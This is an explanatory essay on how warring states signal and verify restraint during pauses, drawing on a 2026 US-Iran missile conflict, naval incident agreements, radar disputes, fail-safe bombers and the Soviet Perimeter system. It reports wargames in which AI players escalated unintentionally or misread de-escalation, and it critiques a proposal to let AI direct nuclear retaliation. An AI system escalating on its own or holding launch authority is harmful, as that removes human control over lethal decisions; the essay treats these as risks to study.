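Al-Monitor's *US military helped Israel intercept Iran's missiles* (2026) notes that the White House had publicly opposed Israeli strikes near Beirut. The United States thus used its own interceptors to limit the consequences for Israel of an attack Washington hadn't wanted. An ally that always supplies missile defense has less influence over when others need it, though refusing to supply it would have left Israeli civilians to suffer for their government's decision.

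A wider truce between the United States and Iran collapsed on July 8, and nearly two weeks of nightly attacks followed. One Iranian missile got past the defenses at a base in Jordan and killed American soldiers. In late July the United States stopped its strikes for two nights, and Iran's army spokesman then said Iran had halted its attacks too, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran says halts Middle East attacks as US holds fire* (2026).

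Fear of running out of interceptors was apparently one reason for the American halt. *The interceptor crisis behind the Iran war pause* (Crissy, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Trump had set aside plans for a major escalation partly because Iran's response could deplete the interceptors in the region. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had warned privately that the military could resume large-scale fighting but would risk a dangerous shortage. Eran Ortal, a retired Israeli general, told Crissy that nobody could yet know whether the shortage had been decisive.

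In the missile exchange, if A can stop only five missiles instead of 20 while B can still stop 20, the hits A takes after striking first rise from 20 to 35, so A has more to lose by attacking. If B is the one that can stop only five, A can expect five hits instead of 20, which makes B a more tempting target. A shortage of interceptors can thus discourage the side that has it from breaking a pause and encourage the other side to break it.

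The July halt was over by the end of the month, when Stars and Stripes reported a new "heavy wave of strikes" on Iran. The fighting slowed in August and resumed in September. In October, Trump promised not to resume strikes before the November 3 elections.

The smaller clashes that followed were largely about air and missile defenses. On November 2 American forces hit Iranians on Qeshm Island who had been firing anti-aircraft missiles at American planes, and an American official called the strikes "defensive". Iran accused American aircraft of violating its airspace and sent drones against air-defense radars in Bahrain, where one destroyed a Patriot radar on November 21, according to The New York Times. Each government could say it was defending itself, even as it made the other easier to attack. In the worked example, if B knocked out A's defense and kept its own, its retaliation would land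 40 hits instead of 20. In early December the United States and Iran were still trading small attacks.

### Who gains from a pause

A side that is running out of interceptors gains more from a pause, at least at first. If Iran fires 100 of 2,000 missiles and its opponent uses its last interceptors against them, Iran still has 1,900 missiles and its opponent has no interceptors left to stop the next one. Army Times (2026) notes that well before that point, crews may have to save interceptors for the most valuable targets and accept more risk elsewhere. A pause immediately stops the interceptor stockpile from shrinking, even if no new interceptors arrive.

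In *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, Park sees no good alternative to Patriot and THAAD against ballistic missiles, because the Navy's ships were generally too far away to help.

A pause also helps the attacker, since it spares the attacker's launchers and factories and gives it time to restock. South China Morning Post's *How Iran used US ceasefire to replenish its depleted missile stockpiles* (2026) reports that intelligence analysts believe Iran probably used the eight-week truce to restock, partly with Russian-made missiles. In November, American intelligence agencies estimated that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026) adds that officials had low confidence in the estimate.

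The United States had about 1,000 to 1,100 Patriot and THAAD interceptors left in July, enough to engage only 500 to 550 missiles if crews fired two at each. Israel and the Gulf states have their own interceptors, and many of Iran's missiles would miss or fail, so the real shortfall of interceptors is smaller than it looks.

Over a longer pause, the balance depends on production. At the rates Park gives, the United States receives about 27 Patriot and 8 THAAD interceptors a month, enough for 17 missiles at two interceptors per missile. If Iran adds more than 17 usable missiles a month, its arsenal grows faster than the number of missiles the United States can defend against, even though the American stockpile is also growing. Outsiders don't know how many Iran actually adds.

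The manufacturer plans to increase its capacity to 2,000 Patriot and 400 THAAD interceptors a year. If it reached both targets and the United States kept all of them, the United States would receive 200 interceptors a month, enough for 100 missiles. A long pause might therefore favor Iran for the first few years and the United States after that. This would give Iran a reason to resume fighting before the new interceptors arrived, so a pause that begins because one side is short of interceptors may be most likely to break down just before that side has restocked.

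## Naval incident agreements: how an opponent can see restraint

A paused force that keeps its defenses on, as Israel did during its 2025 ceasefire with Iran, needs another way to show that it isn't preparing to attack. The American and Soviet navies agreed on one in 1972 while keeping their guns loaded and radars on.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

During the 1960s, the American and Soviet navies routinely harassed each other. Planes flew low over ships, ships bumped each other, and crews practiced attacks on nearby rivals. On May 25, 1968, a Soviet bomber made several close passes of the American carrier Essex and then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing the bomber's crew (Pedrozo, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, 2012). Exactly four years later, the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA).

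INCSEA limited what the two sides' forces could do near each other, not how many ships or weapons they had. Ships had to keep well clear of one another and out of the way of a carrier launching aircraft. Surveillance ships could keep watching from a safe distance. Aircraft could not fly mock attacks or perform aerobatics over ships. Under the rule that matters most for a pause, ships could not simulate attacks by "aiming guns, missile launchers, torpedo tubes" (quoted in Raynova, 2016, *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area*).

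A loaded gun that points along its own ship's deck has to turn before it can hit a ship alongside, and a lookout can see it turn. Before 1972, a captain who saw guns turn toward his ship had to guess whether it was another drill. After that, neither navy was supposed to aim guns at the other's ships in drills, so a turning gun was a much clearer warning.

Ships also had to use agreed international signals when they maneuvered near each other. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each side normally gave three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft. The navies sent complaints through the naval attachés in the two capitals and met every year to review them.

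The agreement set no minimum distance, so captains had to judge for themselves what "well clear" meant. *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* notes that the agreement also had no rules for submarines operating against each other, because the United States insisted on leaving them out. Visible restraint was therefore easiest to arrange among ships that each side could already see.

### Whether incidents fell

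Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years, but he takes the figure from another author and gives no underlying count. John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Relations between the superpowers also improved in the early 1970s, which could explain part of the drop.

The annual reviews are better evidence because they connect specific complaints to specific changes. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) quotes Lehman as saying that the Americans raised patterns of Soviet harassment at the meetings "and those practices stopped". The US Navy in turn changed how its fighters approached Soviet bombers flying toward its exercises.

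The reviews also continued when relations were bad. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States complained of eight incidents around the landing ship Harlan County in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow that May. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the review was the place to seek redress, and that the Soviets might treat a postponement as a breach. The Americans went to Moscow but skipped the lavish parties outside the city. Their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy hadn't invaded Afghanistan. The two navies were still meeting in June 2016, two years after Russia annexed Crimea, according to U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA*.

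INCSEA's hardest early test was the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean. Pedrozo credits the agreement with helping to prevent serious incidents, although the Soviet fleet practiced attacks on American carriers there. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. *Autonomy and International Stability* (Center for a New American Security, 2024) concludes that INCSEA made collisions and near-collisions rarer and less severe but did not end them. Parties to a pause agreement modeled on INCSEA should expect some violations and have a way to discuss them before either side retaliates.

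### The 2014 code

On April 22, 2014, naval leaders from more than 20 countries, including the United States, China and Japan, met in Qingdao and adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, according to U.S. Pacific Fleet's *Navy Leaders Agree to Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea* (2014). The code gives ships a list of English radio phrases and colored flares to fire in certain situations. It also advises captains not to aim guns, missiles or fire-control radar at another country's vessel, according to Naval Technology's *Pacific navies agree to adopt CUES to prevent conflicts*. The code is not legally binding, and officers quoted in gCaptain's *Pacific accord on maritime code could help prevent conflicts* called it no more than a "rules of the road" manual.

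The mention of radar reflects how warships had changed since 1972. Missiles in an Aegis destroyer's vertical cells launch straight up and turn in flight, so a lookout can't see a launcher being aimed. A fire-control radar, which tracks a target precisely enough to guide a weapon, may still have to point at the target, but people can't see its beam. Often only the target's own receiver detects the beam, and nobody else can check what the receiver recorded.

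Pedrozo opposed an American agreement with China on the INCSEA model partly because most Chinese harassment of American ships came from law enforcement agencies and civilian vessels, which a deal between navies would not bind. A pause that covers only the two fleets would also fail to bind coast guards and armed fishing boats.

### Two disputes over radar

On December 20, 2018, the South Korean destroyer Gwanggaeto the Great was helping a North Korean fishing boat in the Sea of Japan when a Japanese P-1 patrol plane approached. Japan said the destroyer held its fire-control radar on the plane several times. South Korea replied that the ship had been using its search radar to find the boat. It said the crew had pointed a camera mounted on the fire-control radar at the plane but had not turned on the radar beam. South Korea also accused the plane of flying dangerously low and close, while Japan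 said it had kept a safe distance.

Both governments published videos. Japan also released the radar signal as a sound recording, but South Korea said it didn't show where the signal came from. Japan offered to exchange data, but South Korea would not hand over details of the destroyer's radar. In June 2024 the two defense ministers agreed to follow the 2014 code in future but did not settle what had happened.

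Japan made another accusation on December 6, 2025, saying that Chinese J-15 fighters from the carrier Liaoning had twice directed their radar at Japanese F-15s southeast of Okinawa, beyond what safe flight required. China said the Japanese jets had repeatedly disrupted training it had announced beforehand, and that fighters normally use their search radar during such training. China also released a recording of a radio message to a Japanese ship. Japan acknowledged the message but said it did not include the details needed to avoid the area.

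The two countries' accusations continued. In June 2026 Chinese state television showed footage of encounters with Japanese ships and planes during the Liaoning's next long deployment (Wei, 2026, *China says it warned off multiple Japanese ‘provocations’ during carrier drills*). *Outrageously audacious! Japan actually simulated an attack on the Liaoning aircraft carrier* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese state newspaper's report, relayed a claim that Japan had also carried out simulated attacks. From a carrier's deck, a plane approaching to take photographs can look much like one practicing an attack.

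### Why a defensive radar can look like an attack

A search radar sweeps a wide area and its beam hits each object every few seconds. A fire-control radar traditionally holds a narrow beam on one object, and if that object is an aircraft, the steady signal sets off an alarm in its cockpit. On many modern ships and fighters, one antenna does both jobs, switching its beam electronically between searching and tracking. A pilot may then have trouble telling from the warning receiver whether the other side is observing closely or taking the last step before a launch.

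The pilot also has little time to find out. An interceptor traveling at 900 meters a second from a ship 30 kilometers away arrives in about 33 seconds. Some pilots will turn away when the alarm sounds, but others may fire first, as an American F-16 pilot did in 2003 when a Patriot radar locked onto the jet.

Turning the radars off wouldn't necessarily reassure the other side. A fleet planning a surprise attack often keeps its radars off to avoid being located, and a fleet without radar can't see a stray missile in time to defend itself. A pause agreement could instead let ships search freely and track anything as fast as a missile at any distance, but hold a radar beam on slow aircraft only within 10 kilometers. Both sides would keep their patrol planes outside that range. Pilots who followed the rules would then seldom hear a lock-on alarm, at least from ships with separate search and fire-control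 radars.

### Sorting the indicators

The harder a posture indicator is to fake, the more an opponent can learn from it, and the longer it takes to reverse, the longer that information stays useful.

| Indicator of a defense-only posture | How a side could fake it | Time to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Ships have moved out of range | Hard with large ships; submarines and drone boats could stay behind | Hours to days |
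| Launchers hold no strike missiles | Easy without inspection, since closed cells look alike | A day or more for a ship's cells; much less for many truck launchers |
| Refueling and support aircraft have gone home | Possible with decoy flights, or by planning an attack that doesn't need them | Hours to days |
| Only search radars are on | Fairly easy, because one antenna may search and track | Seconds |
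| Attack drones are on the ground | Easy with small drones, using decoys, sheds or trucks | Minutes |
| Software is in a defensive mode | Very easy; the opponent has only a statement | Under a second |

The value of moving ships away depends on what they carry. The warning it gives is

(distance − weapon range) ÷ speed.

If a destroyer's only anti-ship weapon is an SM-6 with a range of 370 kilometers, and it withdraws to 700 kilometers from the opponent, it needs six hours at its top speed of 55 kilometers an hour to come back within range. If it carries Tomahawks that reach 1,600 kilometers, it must withdraw to more than 1,900 kilometers to give the same warning. At either distance, it can no longer defend the port it was protecting. Signals that are hard to fake tend to require sacrifices like this, which is why governments prefer to make statements.

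Refueling aircraft are cheaper to move and fairly easy to watch. In June 2025, flight trackers noticed about 30 American tankers crossing the Atlantic several days before American bombers struck Iran. The tankers were a good sign that a strike was possible. But the United States also sent some bombers west over the Pacific as a decoy, which drew some observers' attention away from the bombers flying east to carry out the attack.

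Suppose an admiral thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the other side is planning to attack. If it announces that its strike software is locked, the estimate should stay at 25 percent, because an attacker would say the same thing. Now suppose that it sends its tankers home, which 80 percent of peaceful opponents would do but only 10 percent of attackers. The chance of an attack falls to

(0.25 × 0.1) ÷ (0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.8) = 4 percent.

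If attackers have enough long-range missiles to do without tankers, perhaps 60 percent of them would also send their tankers home. The chance of an attack then falls only to 20 percent. These invented figures illustrate that an indicator is worth watching only if an attacker would lose much by imitating it. The calculation also needs repeating whenever the tankers have had time to come back.

A software mode fails on both counts, and an inspection would help little because an operator can change the code afterward. An opponent could test the mode from outside by provoking a missile boat, for example with a drone flown at it, but this is dangerous during a pause. Even if the boat holds fire, it may have orders to attack later. The United States already had trouble proving that its missile-defense launchers in Romania couldn't fire Tomahawks, even though that argument was at least partly about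 hardware.

CNAS makes a similar distinction for uncrewed ships and aircraft. Outsiders can often check where these craft are, how they move and what they broadcast, and can sometimes check whether they carry weapons. They can't readily check whether a craft is operating autonomously, how it will respond to an attack, or how many small craft are in the area. CNAS recommends that agreements focus on what outsiders can check, since unverifiable promises may create suspicion even when both sides keep them.

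### An incidents agreement for autonomous systems

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "autonomous incidents agreement" in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). Like INCSEA, it would regulate behavior, which other countries can observe even when they can't read the systems' code. States would agree on how their autonomous ships and aircraft act near one another, tell each other about deployments in disputed areas, and perhaps set up a hotline for incidents. They could also keep autonomous systems out of some areas. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, published after November 2024, also suggests an agreement modeled on INCSEA.

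Horowitz and Scharre also suggest a "shoot-second" rule, under which autonomous systems fire only if someone fires at them first. If every country followed it and no system made a mistake, no battle could start. But the rule would also allow return fire after a stray shot, which could set off the machine-speed exchange that a pause is supposed to stop. A rule that allows shots only at incoming weapons, like the one suggested for a paused destroyer, avoids this.

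Horowitz and Scharre also propose marking autonomous craft with paint, lights or a radio signal that shows how much they can do without a person. A pilot who knows that nobody is steering a boat may give it more room. But "level of autonomy" is vague, and even trained operators sometimes misunderstand their own system's mode. They recognize that markings work only if countries have good reason to use them honestly.

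The obvious way to mark a pause would be a light or broadcast that means "strike weapons off". An attacker would want to fake that signal, just as soldiers can pretend to surrender. Armies mostly avoid false surrenders because the enemy would stop accepting real ones, and a navy that attacked under a false signal would not be believed the next time. That deterrent is weak if the first attack could win the war.

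Existing agreements barely cover uncrewed craft. *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024) points out that the 2014 code does not count uncrewed vessels as warships. In 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel around an American drone over the Black Sea and then hit it, which would have violated INCSEA if the drone had carried a crew. Shugart, a retired submarine commander, wants to extend the American agreements with China to uncrewed craft and add a signal for one that its operators no longer control. That signal would be especially useful during a pause, because an opponent can mistake the behavior of a drone that has lost its link for a deliberate violation.

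Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes a tabletop exercise in which CNAS and the Hoover Institution tested such rules. Experts played a crisis set six years in the future, in which an American carrier group supported the Philippines against China in the South China Sea and both sides had large uncrewed forces. The participants thought the United States should adopt the rules even if China refused or cheated, because predictable American drones would still reduce accidents. But a pause usually comes after a full crisis has begun, and Shugart warns that governments may drop the rules at that point and might deliberately risk drones to apply pressure without killing anyone.

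### Sealed records

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), by the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, proposed a system for checking the software's behavior after the event. It was meant for a treaty that would require a person to order each attack.

When an operator orders an attack, the control station saves a file containing what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the command itself. A computer turns the file into a short code called a hash. Changing even one bit of the file would produce a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. A "glass box", whose design is public, stores the hash with the time of the command. A second box on the weapon stores the hash and the time of firing. If the command came after the shot, or the weapon never received its hash, that command didn't cause the shot.

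The government keeps the file, and inspectors periodically collect only the hashes. The government can hand over the file if someone later accuses it of letting a machine choose the target. The inspectors then compute the hash again and compare it with the one they hold. A match proves that nobody has edited the file since the attack.

The method protects secrets well at first, because a stolen hash reveals nothing about the weapon. But when the government has to open the file, it may reveal how good its sensors are. South Korea's refusal to share radar data in 2019 suggests that some governments would accept lasting suspicion to avoid this. A hash also can't show that the original file was true, since a government could hash a staged video. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, calls for systematic study of how governments could cheat.

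Time is a bigger problem for a pause. Altmann expects inspectors to ask for the files months after an attack, when they no longer affect the fighting. But an admiral whose patrol plane has just been shot down may have an hour to decide whether to retaliate. A neutral government could hold the hashes and inspect a short extract the same day. Altmann suggests a trusted intermediary for use before any treaty exists, though he doesn't propose same-day inspection. Even a slow inquiry might discourage some cheating, because a commander would know that the evidence already existed.

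Automatic defenses are also hard to fit into the scheme. Gubrud and Altmann would allow them under human supervision, but a close-in gun in automatic mode has no firing command to record. Its file would have to show the gun's mode, what the radar detected and which rule the target met. Such a record could establish whether a paused ship fired at a real missile, but it could not prove that the ship's strike missiles would stay locked the next day.

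### How people and machines read the signals

For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND ran a wargame in which players commanded crewed and uncrewed forces and chose how autonomous their systems would be. Players changed these settings to signal resolve and commitment. In a real crisis, the other side couldn't see such a change and might discover it only when the machines reacted faster than expected. In the game, the autonomous systems' speed caused escalation that the players had not intended.

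RAND also concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. RAND drew this judgment from a study it calls exploratory, and the game did not measure it. RAND recommended playing more scenarios, since one game can show that an outcome is possible but not how often it would happen.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a more controlled test from 2023, which randomly varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI. This had no observable effect on their strategy. The results don't necessarily conflict, because CSIS tested how people respond to a rival that has AI, while RAND's players had machines that could act before anyone intervened.

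A September 2026 article in War on the Rocks discusses a wargame in which AI systems played out a crisis between nuclear-armed states. The article says the cause of the AI players' escalation is still unknown and calls for games with controlled conditions and many repetitions. Neither this game nor the earlier ones show whether an AI decision aid would recognize restraint.

A navy could test fairly cheaply whether its own software responds to an opponent's restraint. It could replay the same crisis hundreds of times, with the opponent's tankers near the front in half the runs and at home in the other half, and compare the software's estimates of how likely an attack was. If the estimates hardly differed, the opponent could send its tankers home and the software would still advise the admiral to prepare for an attack.

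## Nuclear forces that turn back, or fire, when orders stop

Governments can also fail to recognize an opponent's restraint, or choose to ignore it. In April 1958 the Soviet Union complained to the United Nations about American nuclear bombers flying toward its borders, although the crews had instructions to turn back unless they received an order to attack. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system with almost the opposite default, which could launch Soviet nuclear missiles after losing contact with the country's leaders.

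### Bombers that went home without an order

In the late 1950s the United States relied mainly on Strategic Air Command (SAC) bombers to deter a Soviet attack, but a surprise strike might have destroyed many of them on the ground. The Air Force's solution, described in the State Department's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* (1958), was to launch the bombers before deciding whether to attack.

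If radar picked up something unidentified, Strategic Air Command would send its alert bombers toward their targets. Each crew would fly to a set point on its route and turn back unless it had received a coded "go" order by then. The Air Force called this procedure "fail-safe". A crew that received the order had to check it with its base and wait for a second order confirming it, according to Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*. Commanders could still call the plane back until it dropped its bombs.

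In tests, 95 percent of the aircraft received the "go" word. At that rate, if SAC launched 100 bombers in a real war, about 95 would attack and five would turn back by mistake. After a false alarm, all 100 would turn back. If SAC had instead told crews to attack unless recalled, and the recall also reached 95 percent, all 100 would attack in a real war, but about five would also attack after a false alarm. The Air Force gave up a little striking power to avoid that. The loss would have been larger in an actual war than the test results imply, since the Soviet Union could have jammed the order or destroyed the transmitters.

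President Dwight Eisenhower asked whether the bombers could circle at the turn-back point to give him more time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff liked the idea, but most of the planes needed nearly all their fuel to reach their targets and a landing field afterward, so only a few could wait. The procedure therefore delayed his decision by some hours, but he still had to make it once the bombers reached the turn-back point.

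It also worked only for weapons that could turn around. The Air Force memo warned that nobody could call back a missile after a false alarm, and the United States was about to deploy long-range missiles in large numbers.

### The complaint at the United Nations

On April 18, 1958, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, called for an urgent meeting of the UN Security Council to stop the flights. He said that American generals might fail to recall the planes in time. If Soviet bombers took off whenever something odd appeared on a Soviet radar screen, he said, the two air fleets might meet over the Arctic, and each would conclude that the other was attacking.

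The United States denied that its bombers were making provocative flights toward the Soviet Union. According to Time, it based the denial on the fact that no bomber launched because of an unidentified radar signal had ever reached its turn-back point. That claim did not cover the test launches that SAC also ordered constantly, in which crews headed toward their turn-back points without knowing whether the alert was real.

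The Soviet Union withdrew its first draft resolution on April 21. The United States then proposed an international inspection zone in the Arctic to guard against surprise attack. On May 2, ten of the Security Council's 11 members voted for the zone and the Soviet Union vetoed it (UN Security Council, *Security Council Official Records*, 1958). Only the Soviet Union voted for its new draft against the flights. The American ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge, said the Soviets wanted to keep the bombers on the ground as "sitting ducks for a surprise attack". The Soviet delegate called the inspection plan propaganda.

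American analysts doubted that the Soviets were really afraid. The CIA (1958) thought the complaint was meant to put the United States on the defensive before a possible summit. *Soviet Propaganda on the Nature of the Nuclear War Threat* (1958), a study by the U.S. Foreign Broadcast Information Service, counted 249 Soviet radio commentaries on the flights in the two weeks around the protest, of which only 15 were broadcast to Soviet listeners and the rest to foreigners. The Americans were looking for an advantage too. *Memorandum From Walmsley (IO) to Herter*, a planning paper, listed the benefits of an American resolution, including shifting the pressure onto Moscow and dramatizing its refusal to compromise.

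Even if the complaint was mostly propaganda, Gromyko had identified a real weakness. A bomber that will turn back flies the same course as one that will attack until it reaches the turn-back point. The Soviets could have checked the turn more easily than any other part of the procedure, but American planners had arranged it to be out of their sight. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 367th Meeting of the National Security Council* records that the planners designed the flights to avoid alerting Soviet radar, and that the Joint Chiefs expected no Soviet reaction because the Soviets would not recognize a launch for what it was. The deputy defense secretary admitted that each side would probably learn something about the other's flights through intelligence. The CIA's director saw no need to study how the Soviets might react.

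SAC had also used its bombers as a threat. Time reports that SAC put crews in the air during the 1956 Suez crisis so that they would appear on Soviet radar. After that, a Soviet officer who learned that American bombers were heading north could not tell whether they were responding to a false alarm, practicing, delivering a warning or going to war.

A default can reassure an opponent only if the opponent knows about it and believes it. The Soviets knew about this one because the Pentagon had been publicizing it since November 1957. But press releases approved by the Pentagon had apparently led to the protest, and the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Eisenhower and Herter* describes the president's distress about this. Getting people to believe in the default was harder, even in the United States. After the novel *Fail-Safe* (1962) and the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964)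 imagined how the controls over American bombers might break down, the Air Force made a film to show that the president was in charge but never used it publicly, according to the National Security Archive.

During the 1960s SAC kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock. After one crashed near Greenland in January 1968, the Soviet Government protested again about the "dangerous and even aggressive nature" of the flights. The United States then stopped flying routine patrols with nuclear weapons aboard, a change the Soviets could observe.

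### How Perimeter works

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that Soviet radars gave too little warning for leaders to rely on launching before an American attack arrived. The Soviet Union therefore planned to absorb the first strike and fire back with what survived. That plan would fail if the strike killed everyone who could give the order, or cut them off from the missiles. Perimeter was meant to get the order through even then, in five steps.

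1. The leaders activate it in a crisis. In peacetime the launch system physically cannot carry out a launch order. After an alarm, the leaders can send a "preliminary command" that switches on the channels for launch orders and gives a reserve command post conditional authority to use them.
2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The reserve post checks whether it has lost contact with both the leaders and the main command post of the General Staff, the top military headquarters.
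4. If there have been explosions and contact is gone, the post can issue a launch order. A small duty crew works there, in a bunker.
5. Command rockets take off, carrying radio transmitters instead of warheads. They fly over the missile fields for about half an hour and send launch orders directly to the missiles, bypassing the local crews.

American intelligence watched a test of the Perimeter system on November 13, 1984, but did not at first understand it. Blair (1993) later reconstructed the test in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed important details. A command rocket took off from the Kapustin Yar test site and relayed an order to an SS-18, a heavy intercontinental missile in Kazakhstan. About 40 minutes after the first launch, the SS-18 left its silo and flew toward the Kamchatka peninsula.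 Perimeter went on duty in 1985, and in 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said it was still in service.

### How automatic it is

The best evidence is that people remained part of Perimeter, although its nickname, the Dead Hand, suggests a fully automatic system. Sources differ on how much those people had to decide.

Blair, a former American missile officer, wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. Colonel Valery Yarynich, the most important Russian witness, helped to perfect the system, which West Hawaii Today (2012) calls "partially automatic". The journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed Yarynich and others for *The Dead Hand* (2009), reported that Soviet leaders had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it in favor of one with duty officers. According to Podvig's reading of Soviet documents,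 officials in the 1980s also discussed an automatic mode that they would switch on in a time of danger, after warning the adversary, but the idea did not get enough support and the system never operated that way.

These accounts mostly fit together, since a human crew can act first and everything after that can be automatic. They leave open whether the officers could refuse. Podvig says that nobody outside knows how much freedom the reserve post had. Officers who are underground after nuclear explosions, with no one to call and orders to launch when certain conditions are met, may have little more real control than the Patriot crews in Iraq, who trusted what their screens showed.

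Blair writes that from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s, some US commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. US policy was not purely fail-safe either. Like the Soviet Union, the United States gave people conditional permission to fire, but with less machinery.

### Why a fail-deadly system might make leaders more patient

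Perimeter gives an attacker less reason to strike first and kill the Soviet leadership, because the missiles may fly anyway. Its defenders also argue that it lets leaders wait. A leader who sees missiles on a warning screen, and believes that being killed would prevent any retaliation, has only minutes to decide whether to launch. With Perimeter, that leader can send the preliminary command and wait to see whether the attack is real.

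The firing threshold used earlier for guns shows how this works. A leader who cares only about these two losses should launch at once if the probability *p* that the attack is real satisfies

*p* > *W* / ((1 − *r*)*L* + *W*),

where *W* is the loss from starting a nuclear war by mistake, *L* is the loss from failing to retaliate against a real attack, and *r* is the probability that retaliation will happen even if the leader waits. Suppose that *L* and *W* are equal. If retaliation after waiting has only a 20 percent chance, the leader should launch at 56 percent confidence. If Perimeter raises that chance to 90 percent, the leader should wait until the confidence passes 91 percent.

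A false alarm on September 26, 1983, shows why the extra patience could matter. A Soviet satellite system reported several missile launches from the United States, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false. Podvig's account suggests that war was less close than people often say, because Soviet procedure was to wait for actual explosions. But leaders can wait that long only if they trust that someone could still retaliate afterward.

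### What can go wrong

RAND lists a false indication of attack from the Dead Hand as one of three main paths to an accidental nuclear war. Perimeter's conditions make this unlikely, but they are not independent, because a nuclear explosion in Moscow would probably set off the sensors and cut communications with the leaders at once. Suppose that in a given crisis the chance of an accidental or unauthorized nuclear explosion in Moscow is one in 100,000, and the chance that communications fail for some ordinary reason is one in 1,000. The chance of meeting both conditions is then close to one in 100,000, rather than the one in 100 million that comes from multiplying the two. Soviet designers wanted an unauthorized launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, but they couldn't test for causes they hadn't thought of.

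The Soviet Union did not tell the United States how its nuclear command system worked, and a secret threat of retaliation can't deter anyone. For its first eight years or so, Perimeter therefore did little to discourage a strike on the Kremlin, except perhaps through rumors. It could still have made Soviet leaders more patient, which required only that they know about it. The deterrence and patience arguments thus support different policies on whether to disclose such a system.

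Telling the Americans about Perimeter might not have worked. The United States was skeptical when the Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first. Publicly announcing that Perimeter had just been activated could also have looked like a last preparation for war.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can stop the attack once it starts. SAC could recall a bomber for hours after takeoff. The Soviet default assumes that lost contact means the leaders are dead, when the cause may be only a broken cable. If a surviving leader had restored contact with the bunker just after the command rockets took off, the rockets would already have been sending launch orders, and nobody could have recalled the missiles that received them.

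In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn imagined an extreme fail-deadly system, a "doomsday machine" that could destroy all human life. A computer connected to sensors would set it off if enough nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, and nobody could intervene. Kahn judged the machine against the qualities a good deterrent should have and found it frightening, certain to respond, persuasive and perhaps cheap. It might also be made unlikely to go off by accident. But it was not controllable, and Kahn rejected it because a single failure would kill far too many people.

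Perimeter is much smaller than Kahn's machine, and leaders have to switch it on first. His objection still partly applies, because making the response more certain generally removes chances to stop it.

### The proposal for an American Dead Hand

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons, including hypersonic ones and stealthy nuclear cruise missiles, were leaving an American president less time to detect an attack, decide how to respond and send orders. One remedy they proposed was a system based on artificial intelligence that would detect an attack and direct the nuclear forces according to responses chosen in advance.

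The best argument for Perimeter is that it lets leaders wait until after the first explosions to respond. That argument does little for this proposal, because a system built to respond before a fast attack arrives has to act on warning data, when the chance of a false alarm is highest. The president would choose the responses calmly, months in advance, but the machine would determine whether to carry them out.

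The proposal was poorly received. In *Strangelove redux*, Field (2019) described it as giving artificial intelligence control over the launch button. In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) wrote that an American Dead Hand "should remain a dead issue". Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's artificial intelligence center, said nuclear command and control was the one area where he would hold back from using the technology.

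There are also practical reasons to doubt it. American missile submarines on patrol would very likely survive a surprise attack, so the United States could reduce the time pressure by ensuring that a surviving leader's order reaches them. A learning system would also have no real nuclear attacks to learn from, only simulations and false alarms. Lowther and McGiffin were right, though, that submarines do not solve the problem if nobody survives to give the order. A list of successors in different places addresses that without a machine, but slowly.

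### What the United States and China agreed

On November 16, 2024, Joe Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to a White House statement quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). An American official told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement jointly before, according to a transcript from the American Presidency Project.

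The statement is short and has no means of verification. It does not define human control, which might therefore include a Perimeter crew following a checklist in a bunker, or a president approving whatever a computer recommends because only four minutes are left. It also does not bind Russia, which has the Perimeter system.

The following month Congress made it American policy that carrying out a president's nuclear decisions should require positive human action. In late 2025 most members of the UN General Assembly supported a resolution on the risks of putting artificial intelligence into nuclear command systems, but the United States and Russia voted against it. Nuclear powers often resist outside rules about how they run their arsenals, even rules similar to those they say they already follow, so the votes don't necessarily mean that either government wants machines to decide.

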